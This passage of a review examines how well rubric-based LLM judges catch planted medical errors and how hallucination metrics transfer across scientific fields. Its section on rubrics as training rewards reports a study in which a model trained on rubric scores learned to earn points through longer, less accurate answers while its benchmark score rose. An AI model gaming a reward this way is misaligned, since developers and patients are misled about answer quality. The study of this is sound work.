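2. Two models decide which error types could apply to the answer, and both have to agree. For example, a dosage error is possible only if the answer discusses medication.
3. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, inserts one error and otherwise preserves the answer.
4. A program checks the size of the edit. For a dosage error, the model can remove up to six tokens and add up to six.
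5. A judge checks that the error is of the intended type, could affect diagnosis or treatment, and fits the surrounding text. If the edit fails either check, the model gets one more attempt.
6. The benchmark's usual judge scores the original and altered answers separately, one criterion at a time.

The model that inserted the errors never saw the rubric, so this tests whether rubrics catch errors not written with their criteria in mind. *Automated Rubrics for Reliable Evaluation of Medical Dialogue Systems* (2026) had used an easier test, in which a model wrote errors to contradict the rubric.

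Twelve reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist) then judged whether the error in each of 117 pairs of answers could change the patient's diagnosis or management. Two reviewers assessed each pair, and the answer was yes in 80.3% of the 234 reviews. In one pair, the altered answer suggested aspirin for a child with an ear infection. Aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a dangerous condition, in children.

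The two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of the pairs. Most of the disagreement was about fabricated evidence, overconfidence, additional diagnoses and unnecessary urgency. For these four types they agreed on only 36% of pairs, less than the 55% expected by chance. For example, one altered answer about hair transplants cited an invented study for a correct statistic. A physiotherapist thought this would not affect the patient's care, while a doctor thought it could persuade the patient to have the operation. The reviewers saw the altered passage highlighted, so their answers show how much the errors matter, not how easily a clinician would notice them.

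### Results on three benchmarks

Farrow and colleagues used a sample of 500 HealthBench questions and two other benchmarks. HealthBench Professional contains tasks that clinicians might give a model, such as writing notes, and LiveMedBench contains real cases from the internet. The table shows how often the original answer scored higher than the altered one.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Original higher | Tie | Altered higher | Paired AUROC |
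|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

Some of the original answers' wins are probably due to noise in the scoring. When GPT-4.1 scored the same HealthBench answers again, the outcome changed for 13% of the pairs. If noise caused all of the altered answers' wins and an equal number of the original answers' wins, the rubrics detected about 20% of the errors on HealthBench, 9% on LiveMedBench and 3% on HealthBench Professional.

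Many of HealthBench Professional's ties probably occur because it averages only about two criteria per question, compared with 11 for HealthBench. Within HealthBench, questions with more criteria did have fewer ties, but their AUROC was about the same because the extra criteria often broke ties in favour of the altered answer.

Changing the judge model improves detection of some types of error. On 2,039 HealthBench pairs with errors planted by another model, the AUROC was 0.608 for GPT-4.1, 0.619 for GLM 5.2 and 0.656 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The largest difference was for unsupported additional diagnoses, where GPT-4.1 scored 0.512 and Gemini scored 0.780. For wrong thresholds, all three judges scored between 0.53 and 0.55.

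### Which errors the rubrics missed

The next table compares 12 of the error types on HealthBench. It leaves out failure to ask for more information, which had only six pairs. Under-triage means advising a patient to wait when the condition needs medical attention, and over-triage means the opposite. A missed contraindication means recommending a treatment that is unsafe for the patient. A threshold error changes a number that determines what to do, such as a blood-pressure target.

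The second column shows the share of reviews in which the reviewer said the error could change diagnosis or management. The third shows how often no question-specific criterion was relevant to the error, according to a majority of three models.

| Error type | Could change care | No relevant criterion | Original higher | Tie | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | 100% | 24% | 73% | 24% | 0.846 |
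| Treatment error | 94% | 45% | 61% | 34% | 0.774 |
| Missed contraindication | 94% | 47% | 57% | 39% | 0.761 |
| Over-triage | 72% | 47% | 47% | 42% | 0.675 |
| Omission | 94% | 35% | 34% | 56% | 0.615 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 78% | 41% | 31% | 56% | 0.593 |
| Overgeneralisation | 67% | 64% | 20% | 70% | 0.552 |
| Dosage error | 100% | 72% | 20% | 69% | 0.541 |
| Overconfidence | 67% | 79% | 18% | 73% | 0.541 |
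| Additional diagnosis | 72% | 80% | 19% | 67% | 0.524 |
| Threshold error | 100% | 88% | 16% | 72% | 0.518 |
| Fabricated evidence | 50% | 95% | 19% | 66% | 0.516 |

The original answer won most of the pairs for only three error types. The reviewers unanimously considered dosage and threshold errors serious, but the rubrics barely detected them. The third column suggests that these errors are hard to foresee. A doctor writing a rubric about chest pain can foresee that a bad answer might tell the patient to wait, but an answer may contain a dozen numbers, and the doctor can't write a criterion for every way each could be wrong. Additions are just as hard to foresee. Farrow and colleagues cite another study of HealthBench, *RubricRobustness* (2026), which found that scores changed a lot when sentences were negated but much less when irrelevant material was added.

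Farrow and colleagues also measured how well single criteria separated the original answers from the altered ones. They report an AUROC of 0.61 for question-specific criteria and 0.54 for generic ones. However, their detailed results show that the 0.61 covers only the 8% of question-specific criteria that were relevant to the planted error. The other 92% scored 0.51. The average question-specific criterion therefore scored roughly 0.52, slightly worse than the average generic one.

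Even the relevant criteria did not distinguish the original answer from the altered one very well. An AUROC of 0.61 means that they favoured the original only about 22 percentage points more often than the altered answer. A criterion can mention a drug without stating its dose, and a criterion that both answers fail can't distinguish them. Missing criteria therefore explain many of the failures, as Farrow and colleagues argue, but not all.

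The more specific a criterion is, the fewer errors it covers. A criterion that states the right dose covers only that dose, while "The answer is medically accurate" covers every dose but relies on the judge to know them. Rubric authors can cover more errors by listing likely mistakes. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) includes a "Pitfall" category for these in its instructions for writing rubrics, but the category is meant for common mistakes, which are the easiest to foresee.

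### When the judge misapplies a criterion

A rubric can also fail because the judge misapplies a criterion that does cover the error. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 3,486 decisions about whether a response met a given criterion, such as a word limit or a required tone. Four models first assessed all the criteria for each response together. Pan and colleagues discarded the decisions on which the models agreed, then had the models assess the remaining criteria one at a time. The decisions on which they now agreed formed the easy set. For the rest, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 reviewed the models' arguments, and the decisions on which those two agreed formed the hard set. Human annotators checked 160 of the final labels and agreed with 85%.

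On the hard set, where guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both scored 56%. GPT-4.1, the judge that Farrow and colleagues used for HealthBench, scored 63%, Gemini 3 Pro scored 83%, and o3 scored 85%. The o3 score is probably inflated because o3 was used to help set the labels. These scores are much lower than a judge's normal accuracy, since the hard set contains only about 7% of the criteria that Pan and colleagues started with.

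On a mixture of easy and hard decisions, GPT-4.1 scored 82% when it judged one criterion at a time and 70% when it assessed the whole list at once, with an explanation required in both cases. Farrow and colleagues already used a separate call for each criterion, but their rubrics still missed most of the planted errors.

Pan and colleagues found that four judges were about as accurate on criteria that forbid certain content (71–88%) as on those that require it (72–87%). A rubric should therefore be able to penalize particular errors if its author can name them. But the study tested only whether models had followed instructions. A judge can see whether a response mentions a forbidden topic without knowing any medicine, but needs medical knowledge to recognize a wrong dose.

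### Naming the types of error in advance

Farrow and colleagues added their own list of error types to the rubric, with a penalty of 7 points for each. With the new criteria, the judge caught 90.6% of the fabricated evidence, 86.4% of the over-triage and 61.8% of the treatment errors. It caught only 2.2% of omissions, 16.7% of threshold errors and 30.8% of dosage errors, which a judge can detect only if it knows the correct dose.

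On most of these criteria, the judge flagged fewer than 2% of the original answers. The exception was failure to ask for more information, which it flagged in about 45%. The judge also confused types of error, flagging at least one other type in 72.5% of the answers with a treatment error. This confusion has little effect on the total score but would mislead a developer who wanted to know what had gone wrong.

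The 90.6% for fabricated evidence overstates how well the judge recognizes fabrication. Farrow and colleagues replaced the invented studies in 30 altered answers with real ones published after 2024, and the judge labeled 29 of them fabricated. In one case, its stated reason was that 2026 was in the future. With real studies from before 2024, it was wrong about 8 out of 10. The criterion seems to penalize almost any mention of a particular study. It flagged only 1.1% of the original answers in the same pairs, but perhaps few of those cited a particular study.

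### Searching for evidence

The second remedy was a simplified version of SAFE, which searches the web for evidence about each claim. Farrow and colleagues ran it on 380 HealthBench pairs that the rubric had scored as ties. They excluded omissions and failures to ask for information, because a missing statement produces no claim to check. SAFE isolated the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of the pairs and labeled 87.5% of those claims unsupported, so it caught about 78% of the planted errors. It did best on dosage errors, fabricated evidence and additional diagnoses, which the rubrics had mostly missed. GPT-4.1 was the judge in both tests, so the improvement came from the search results and from checking each claim, not from a better model.

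SAFE also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified those answers, so some of the flags may be correct. The false-alarm rate per claim could also be low. The answers with dosage errors contained about 36 claims each. If one flagged claim was enough to count an answer as flagged, and false alarms were independent, a rate of about 2% per claim would result in flags on 55% of answers that long.

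Searching therefore helps find passages that a clinician should check, but a rule that rejected every answer with an unsupported claim would reject more than half of the originals. Farrow and colleagues suggest using a medical database instead of general web results. They considered MedScore, a checker that does this, but decided it would cost too much to run.

### Planted errors and the purpose of a rubric

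The planted errors may be harder for a rubric to catch than a model's own mistakes, because the program allowed a wrong diagnosis to affect at most three sentences. A model that made the wrong diagnosis itself would probably also recommend the wrong tests and treatment, and could fail several criteria.

The results also depend on which model wrote the original answers. With the same model planting the errors, the AUROC was 0.664 for answers from OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model much weaker than o3, and 0.608 for answers from o3. This is partly because o3's answers were more than twice as long, and the rubrics missed errors more often in long answers. That is a bad sign for using rubrics to evaluate the best models, which tend to write detailed answers.

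Using unverified original answers is less of a problem for the rubrics than for SAFE. An original answer may contain other errors, but the altered copy contains the same errors plus the planted one, so it should usually score lower.

A tie is a reasonable result if the rubric is meant to measure overall helpfulness rather than detect every error. HealthBench also gives points for communication and completeness, and an answer with one wrong threshold may still be more helpful than most. But a high score on such a rubric is not evidence that an answer is free of dangerous errors, and many readers would assume that an answer with a high score on a medical benchmark has none.

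### Rubrics as training rewards

Developers also use rubric scores to train models, and a model can learn to earn points in ways the rubric writers did not intend. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions, rewarding it for its scores on RubricHub rubrics. GPT-OSS-120B, a fairly accurate judge, calculated the reward. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then compared answers from before and after training, with and without the rubrics.

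In 70% of the prompts where both comparisons had a clear winner, the judges preferred the trained model's answer when they used the rubric and the original model's answer when they did not. The table gives the average ratings without the rubric, on a scale of 1 to 7. The last column shows the change on HealthBench questions.

| Quality | Before training | After training | Change | Change on HealthBench |
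|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

On HealthBench, the trained model's official rubric score rose from 0.21 to 0.31 while its factual correctness fell, so a developer who followed only that score would have thought the model was improving.

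The rubrics' emphasis on including content likely caused the decline. In the training rubrics, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% was for being correct or avoiding something. HealthBench gives 22.5% of its weight to correctness and avoidance, and the decline there was smaller. During training, the answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. They met more of the criteria for including content (up from 27.6% to 42.5%) but slightly fewer of the others (down from 51.6% to 49.6%).

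The fall in factual correctness may reflect longer answers rather than a higher error rate. The judges were told to rate answers by the number of errors, with a 5 for one or two and a 1 for five or more, so a longer answer would lose points even with the same error rate. Among answers to the same question, those that met more of the criteria for including content tended to have more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20), but not a larger share of incorrect claims (−0.01). A claim-level score based on that share might therefore have shown no decline, although a patient reading the longer answer would encounter more false statements.

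A weak judge also gives undeserved credit. When GPT-4o mini calculated the reward, this happened more often as training progressed. Early in training, the three stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited medical criteria, and by the end they rejected 65%. Typically, the answer had met only part of the criterion, implied the required statement without making it, or mentioned the right topic without the right fact. When GPT-OSS-120B calculated the reward, the share rejected stayed between 15% and 21%.

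Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training setup only once, used models for all the ratings, and describe the link between the rubrics' balance and the decline in quality as a correlation. They suggest giving penalties more weight, adding criteria against particular errors, or updating the rubrics during training, but they tested none of these. Updating the rubrics seems the most promising for unforeseen errors, because rubric writers could add a criterion for each new kind of mistake once they saw the model making it.

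## Does a rubric made for one science work in another?

Most of the rubrics described so far were written for medicine, law or travel. A chemist who wants to measure hallucination could have experts write a new one, which takes many hours, or borrow one that already works in another field. A borrowed rubric can look just as sensible in the new field but give much less accurate scores. Five things may or may not carry over: the list of aspects, the wording of the criteria, the judge's knowledge, the cut-offs that turn scores into labels, and the agreement with experts.

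### The list of aspects

GREEN is a metric for radiology reports. A language model compares a generated report with a radiologist's report on the same scan and counts six types of error:

1. Reporting a finding that the radiologist did not
2. Missing a finding
3. Giving the wrong location
4. Giving the wrong severity
5. Mentioning a comparison that is not in the radiologist's report
6. Leaving out a change since an earlier scan

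GREEN is therefore a rubric that also needs a reference text. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, count only clinically significant errors in the score:

$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{m}{m + \sum_{i=1}^{6} e_i}$$

Here $m$ is the number of matching findings and $e_i$ is the number of significant errors of type $i$. A report with four matching findings and one significant error scores 0.8, and a report with no matching findings scores 0.

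The first two types are additions and omissions, which matter in almost any science. The last two assume that a patient may have had an earlier scan, so they would be useless for a text about alloys. The list may need changes even within radiology, because CT reports contain many more measurements than chest X-ray reports, and GREEN has no separate type for a wrong size. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) grades ten attributes of each finding, including its measurements. One of the best CT models it tested stated only 13 of the 1,852 sizes in the findings the model had matched.

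Ruan and colleagues avoid the problem by using a separate checklist for each of their 11 tasks. The checklists average 41 items for a legal statement of facts, 29 for a clinical note, 6 for a description of a molecule and 5 for a description of a protein. Only the procedure is shared across fields, so scores are hard to compare between them. GPT-4o had an F1 of 34.5% for molecules and 10.1% for proteins, but the two checklists cover different things, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean that it hallucinates more about proteins.

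A model could also write the new rubric after reading rubrics for similar questions, as in RubricRAG. But Dhole and Agichtein retrieved the rubrics from the same dataset as the question, so they did not test a new field. With the model's reasoning switched on, using examples from similar questions instead of random health questions raised the rank correlation with scores from physicians' rubrics only from 0.47 to 0.50. A science with no expert rubrics would have none to retrieve, and it is unclear whether health rubrics would help a model write one for chemistry.

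### The wording of the criteria

Experts in different fields can read the same criterion differently. Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, tested this with SciFactCheck, a benchmark of 2,500 concepts, 500 in each of five fields. Eighteen models wrote a 200-word paragraph about each concept and then listed references for it. The benchmark measures three kinds of hallucination separately:

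- **Unverifiable claims.** OpenFActScore, an open version of FActScore, checks claims against a survey paper on the concept, or an encyclopaedia article for the humanities. VeriScore checks them against Google results.
- **Overclaiming.** One measure estimates how certain the wording sounds, and another uses the probability that the model assigned to its own words.
- **Attribution errors.** CiteVal looks up each reference in CrossRef, a database of publications.

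Two annotators in each field then labeled claims from GPT-4o mini and Sonar, a model that searches the web. They decided whether each of the 958 claims was worth checking scientifically and, if so, whether the evidence supported it. The table gives Cohen's kappa, with raw agreement in brackets.

| Field | Two people: worth checking | Two people: supported | OpenFActScore and people | VeriScore and people |
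|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 0.31 (69%) | 0.39 (72%) | −0.02 (58%) | 0.40 (72%) |
| Life sciences | 0.36 (84%) | 0.57 (85%) | 0.13 (67%) | 0.32 (79%) |
| Physical sciences and mathematics | 0.43 (86%) | 0.28 (61%) | 0.05 (56%) | 0.34 (68%) |
| Social and behavioural sciences | 0.24 (72%) | 0.19 (69%) | 0.04 (61%) | 0.20 (68%) |
| Arts and humanities | 0.17 (76%) | 0.06 (73%) | 0.06 (62%) | 0.10 (58%) |
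| All | 0.29 (77%) | 0.30 (72%) | 0.05 (61%) | 0.27 (69%) |

Both engineering annotators thought the claim that micropores are smaller than 2 nanometres was worth checking. They disagreed about a claim that silver nanoparticles provide "superior" antibacterial coatings, with no mention of what they are superior to. In the social sciences, one annotator thought "conflict" was too vague to check and the other took it to mean any kind of conflict. In the humanities, the annotators disagreed about whether a claim about athletics in ancient Athens was scientific at all.

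The kappas exaggerate some of the differences between fields. Humanities annotators judging whether the evidence supported a claim had a much lower kappa than those in the physical sciences (0.06 against 0.28) but higher raw agreement (73% against 61%), probably because one label was much more common in the humanities. VeriScore's poor result in the humanities is more convincing, since kappa and raw agreement are both lowest there.

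The field names in the human study are also broader than the concepts it covered. The annotators' life-science concepts all came from medicine, the engineering ones from materials science, and the physical-science ones from computer science, with topics such as image recognition and deepfakes. The study therefore provides no evidence about physics or chemistry.

In the automatic results, scores on the two certainty measures were about the same in all five fields. Nobody compared these scores with human judgments of overclaiming, so they don't show that the measures are equally accurate in every field. The other measures varied. VeriScore was highest in the life sciences and lowest in the humanities, while CiteVal was highest in the humanities. Abu Ahmad and colleagues rightly refuse to conclude that models are more truthful about some fields than others, because fields differ in both the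 evidence available and what counts as a scientific fact.

### From summaries to stories

Even within one science, a change of genre can make a criterion wrong. In *Hallucination or Creativity*, Argese, Lisena and Troncy (2026) used StoryScore, which combines six parts, to score 76 stories that explain scientific papers to particular audiences. The last two columns compare stories by a Qwen2.5 model before and after further training for the task.

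| Part | Weight | What it measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context recall | 30% | Share of the paper's words that occur in the story | 0.390 | 0.472 |
| BERTScore | 20% | Similarity between the story and the paper | 0.780 | 0.815 |
| Prompt cleanliness | 20% | Absence of leftover instructions | 0.011 | 1.000 |
| Title coverage | 10% | Match between planned and actual section titles | 0.990 | 0.998 |
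| No redundancy | 10% | Absence of repeated three-word phrases | 0.893 | 0.903 |
| No hallucination | 10% | Share of people and organizations in the story that the paper also names | 0.957 | 0.925 |
| StoryScore | | | 0.560 | 0.787 |

The total rose by 0.227 although the hallucination component got worse. Most of the increase (0.198) came from removing leftover instructions. Context recall has the largest weight, and it penalizes a story for replacing technical terms with everyday words, which is often the story's purpose.

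Argese and colleagues gave hallucination a weight of only 10% because none of the detectors they tried was reliable on stories. One story compared HERMES, a system for analysing medical images, to the swift messenger god of Greek myth. A detector that looked for supporting sentences in the paper flagged the comparison as a hallucination. MIRAGE, which rewrites a passage several times and flags ideas that change or disappear, also flagged analogies. GPT-5.1 was closer to human judgment but still flagged harmless context that the paper didn't mention.

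Under a strict definition of faithfulness, these flags are correct, because the paper mentions no Greek god. But they are of little use for evaluating stories, where analogies are part of the task. Jing and colleagues' rule against unsupported adjectives had the same problem with property descriptions meant to be expressive.

The detector that flagged Hermes also missed a serious error in the same story. The paper used "FM" for foundation models, large models that can be adapted to many tasks, but the story expanded it to "flash memory". The detector checked only capitalized words, acronyms and numbers, so it probably found "FM" in the paper and never checked "flash memory". StoryScore's own hallucination part would also miss this error, since flash memory is neither a person nor an organization. These examples come from Argese and colleagues' own reading of a sample of stories, so they show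 ways the detectors can fail but don't measure how often they do.

### The judge's knowledge and evidence

GREEN's judge is a 7-billion-parameter model trained on medical text and then on GPT-4's assessments of chest X-ray reports. On new chest X-ray reports, which averaged 3.1 significant errors, its count differed from GPT-4's by 0.70 on average. On 15 abdominal CT reports, which averaged 9.19 significant errors, its count was off by an average of 5.31. Training on reports from other kinds of scan reduced this to 3.12. Ostmeier and colleagues describe GREEN's performance on unfamiliar data as robust, which is hard to accept when, without that extra training, the average difference was more than half the number of errors. The standard for the CT reports was apparently also GPT-4's count, so the test does not show how a radiologist would have scored them.

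Larger general models seem to have less trouble with a new kind of scan. Corbière and colleagues ran RadMatch on reports of chest and abdominal CT scans, using eight models as judges. Seven of them, including open models that run on a hospital's own computers, agreed with radiologists to a similar degree. The eighth, a small medical model called MedGemma 1.5 4B, often failed to produce validly formatted output.

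If a judge searches for evidence instead of relying on its own knowledge, its verdicts also depend on the quality of that evidence. When VeriScore checked claims about the arts and humanities, it used Facebook more than any other site. The annotators also relied mainly on VeriScore's search results, which probably inflated VeriScore's agreement with the annotators, especially compared with OpenFActScore's.

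CiteVal checks only whether a publication exists, so it would give full credit to a model that cited real but irrelevant books. An annotator checked 115 references on ten concepts and found that 35 were real. Ten of the real ones had nothing to do with the concept, and all ten were in the arts and humanities, the field where CiteVal gave its best scores. The sample is tiny, with two concepts per field.

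### Cut-offs

A score cut-off from one field is easy to copy into another but hard to justify there. *HalluMat* (Vangala, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) compares LLaMA-2 models' answers to materials science questions with verified answers, mainly by the similarity of their embeddings. It treats an answer with a reliability score above 0.7 as factually correct, one from 0.5 to 0.7 as needing review, and one below 0.5 as a hallucination.

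HalluMat's dataset has about 3,270 answers, with 2,346 in the worst category and 57 in the best. Either the models knew very little materials science or many correct answers didn't resemble the verified ones closely enough. Labels from materials scientists could settle this, but the dataset's labels depend on similarity to the verified answers. The reported accuracy of 82.2% therefore doesn't show how often an expert would agree with HalluMat.

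Vangala and colleagues acknowledge that similarity is not enough. For a question about making high-entropy alloys, which mix several metals in large proportions, they want future scoring to check for the relevant thermodynamics, methods such as arc melting, and experimental constraints. Such checks would be close to a question-specific rubric. They also propose extending HalluMat to medicine, chemistry and physics by adding databases from those fields, but they have not tested this.

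A shared cut-off can also create score differences between fields. In SciFactCheck, VeriScore gives full recall only to a paragraph with at least 19 supported claims, the median number of claims across all fields. Engineering paragraphs averaged 22.3 claims and humanities paragraphs 16.9, although they were about the same length. If every claim were supported, a humanities paragraph with 17 claims would score 0.94 and an engineering paragraph with 22 would score 1. This accounts for part of VeriScore's lower scores in the humanities.

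### Agreement with experts

Good agreement in one field is weak evidence of good agreement in another. The best metric in Kulkarni and colleagues' comparison varied by dataset, and Song and colleagues' procedure raised agreement between judges for academic writing but lowered it for literature. Ruan and colleagues found steadier results on legal, clinical, chemical and protein tasks, with kappas of 0.81 to 0.89, but these measure agreement between two judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, rather than agreement with experts.

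GREEN has the most evidence from more than one kind of text. Ostmeier and colleagues compared it with six radiologists' error counts on 200 chest X-ray reports. *CTest-Metric* (Sharma, Bejar and colleagues, 2026) and *CT-FineBench* (2026) then tested it on chest CT reports, and *CT-FineBench* also covered abdominal CT. The table gives rank correlations with the experts. The X-ray column uses Kendall's tau, which depends on how many pairs of reports two rankings put in the same order. The others use Spearman's correlation, which is usually higher for the same data.

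| Metric | Chest X-ray, Ostmeier and colleagues | Chest CT, Sharma and colleagues | Chest CT, *CT-FineBench* | Abdominal CT, *CT-FineBench* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| BERTScore | 0.49 | 0.26–0.35 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE | 0.56 | 0.26–0.35 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| BLEU | 0.35 | 0.26–0.35 | 0.48 | 0.11 |

On chest X-rays, GREEN clearly beat BLEU, but its lead over ROUGE was small and their confidence intervals overlapped. GREEN's plain count of errors did much better than its score, with a correlation of 0.79. This is close to the 0.81 for agreement between radiologists in the paper's table, although the paper's text gives a range of 0.48 to 0.64.

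The two tests on chest CT reports gave contradictory results for GREEN, although both used the CT-RATE dataset. GREEN was the best of eight metrics in one test and far worse than BLEU in the other. The choice of reports may explain some of the contradiction, since Sharma and colleagues used 175 reports on which the eight metrics disagreed most, which could exaggerate the differences between metrics.

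Length is another likely cause. *RadAgent* (2026) found that GREEN's score can drop sharply when the radiologist lists many normal findings and the generated report concentrates on abnormal ones. *RadEval* (2025) retrained GREEN with 50,000 more pairs of reports, including CT, MRI and ultrasound, so there is now more than one version. We can't yet assume that GREEN agrees with radiologists on CT reports as well as it does on X-ray reports.

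A metric can also perform poorly in the field it was designed for. CRG, a metric made for CT reports, correlated negatively with the experts' judgments in Sharma and colleagues' test. It checks only whether a report mentions certain conditions, so it can miss errors in the details.

Corbière and colleagues ran a more careful test on CT reports. They took 100 reports written by radiologists and had Claude Opus 4.8 write three versions of each, with up to seven planted errors. Two radiologists, who did not know which errors had been planted, compared each version with the original and listed every error they found. The next table gives Kendall's tau for the total number of errors. The last row is for Gemma 4 31B, RadMatch's usual judge, when asked only to count the significant errors in one step.

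| Compared with radiologists | Chest X-ray | Chest and abdominal CT |
|---|---|---|
| Another radiologist | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| RadMatch | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Gemma, one step | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The radiologists agreed less on CT, so some of RadMatch's decline reflects a harder task. But RadMatch scored well below the radiologists' level of agreement, while the simple prompt came close to it. RadMatch's detailed rules may suit CT less well than the judge's general knowledge does, although they let people see which finding caused each error.

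The radiologists agreed much less on which errors were significant. Their correlation was 0.40 for significant errors, and RadMatch's was 0.45. They rated only 29% of their listed errors as significant, although every planted error was meant to be significant. A rubric that depends on the word "significant" will be hard to transfer to a field where experts have not agreed on what it means.

### A fair test of transfer

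A fair test would apply the rubric, unchanged, to texts from the new field. Experts in that field would score the texts, because judges can agree with each other and still be wrong in the same way. The test would also need planted errors of the kinds that matter in that field, and a reference-based metric for comparison, since the rubric might do no better than BERTScore. The table shows which studies meet these conditions.

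| Study | Same rubric | New experts | Planted errors | Reference-based metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues (GREEN on CT) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Corbière and colleagues (RadMatch on CT) | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Abu Ahmad and colleagues (five fields) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ruan and colleagues (11 tasks) | No | No | No | No |

Only Sharma and colleagues meet all four. They used Llama 3.1 8B to insert errors into radiologists' reports, and GREEN fell by 0.08 after one error, 0.13 after two and 0.61 after several. BERTScore fell by only 0.02 after several. Nobody independently checked the inserted errors, which mostly swapped left and right or negated a finding, and only two experts rated the reports. RadMatch used the same attributes and rules for CT as for X-rays but different worked examples, so the two rubrics were not quite the same.

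Both of these studies moved a metric from one kind of scan to another within a single medical specialty. None of the studies here put a rubric from one science through all four tests in another. In a fairly small first attempt, chemists could apply GREEN's error types for additions, omissions and wrong locations to descriptions of molecules, including some that put a chemical group in the wrong place. They could then compare the results with their own scores and with BERTScore's.
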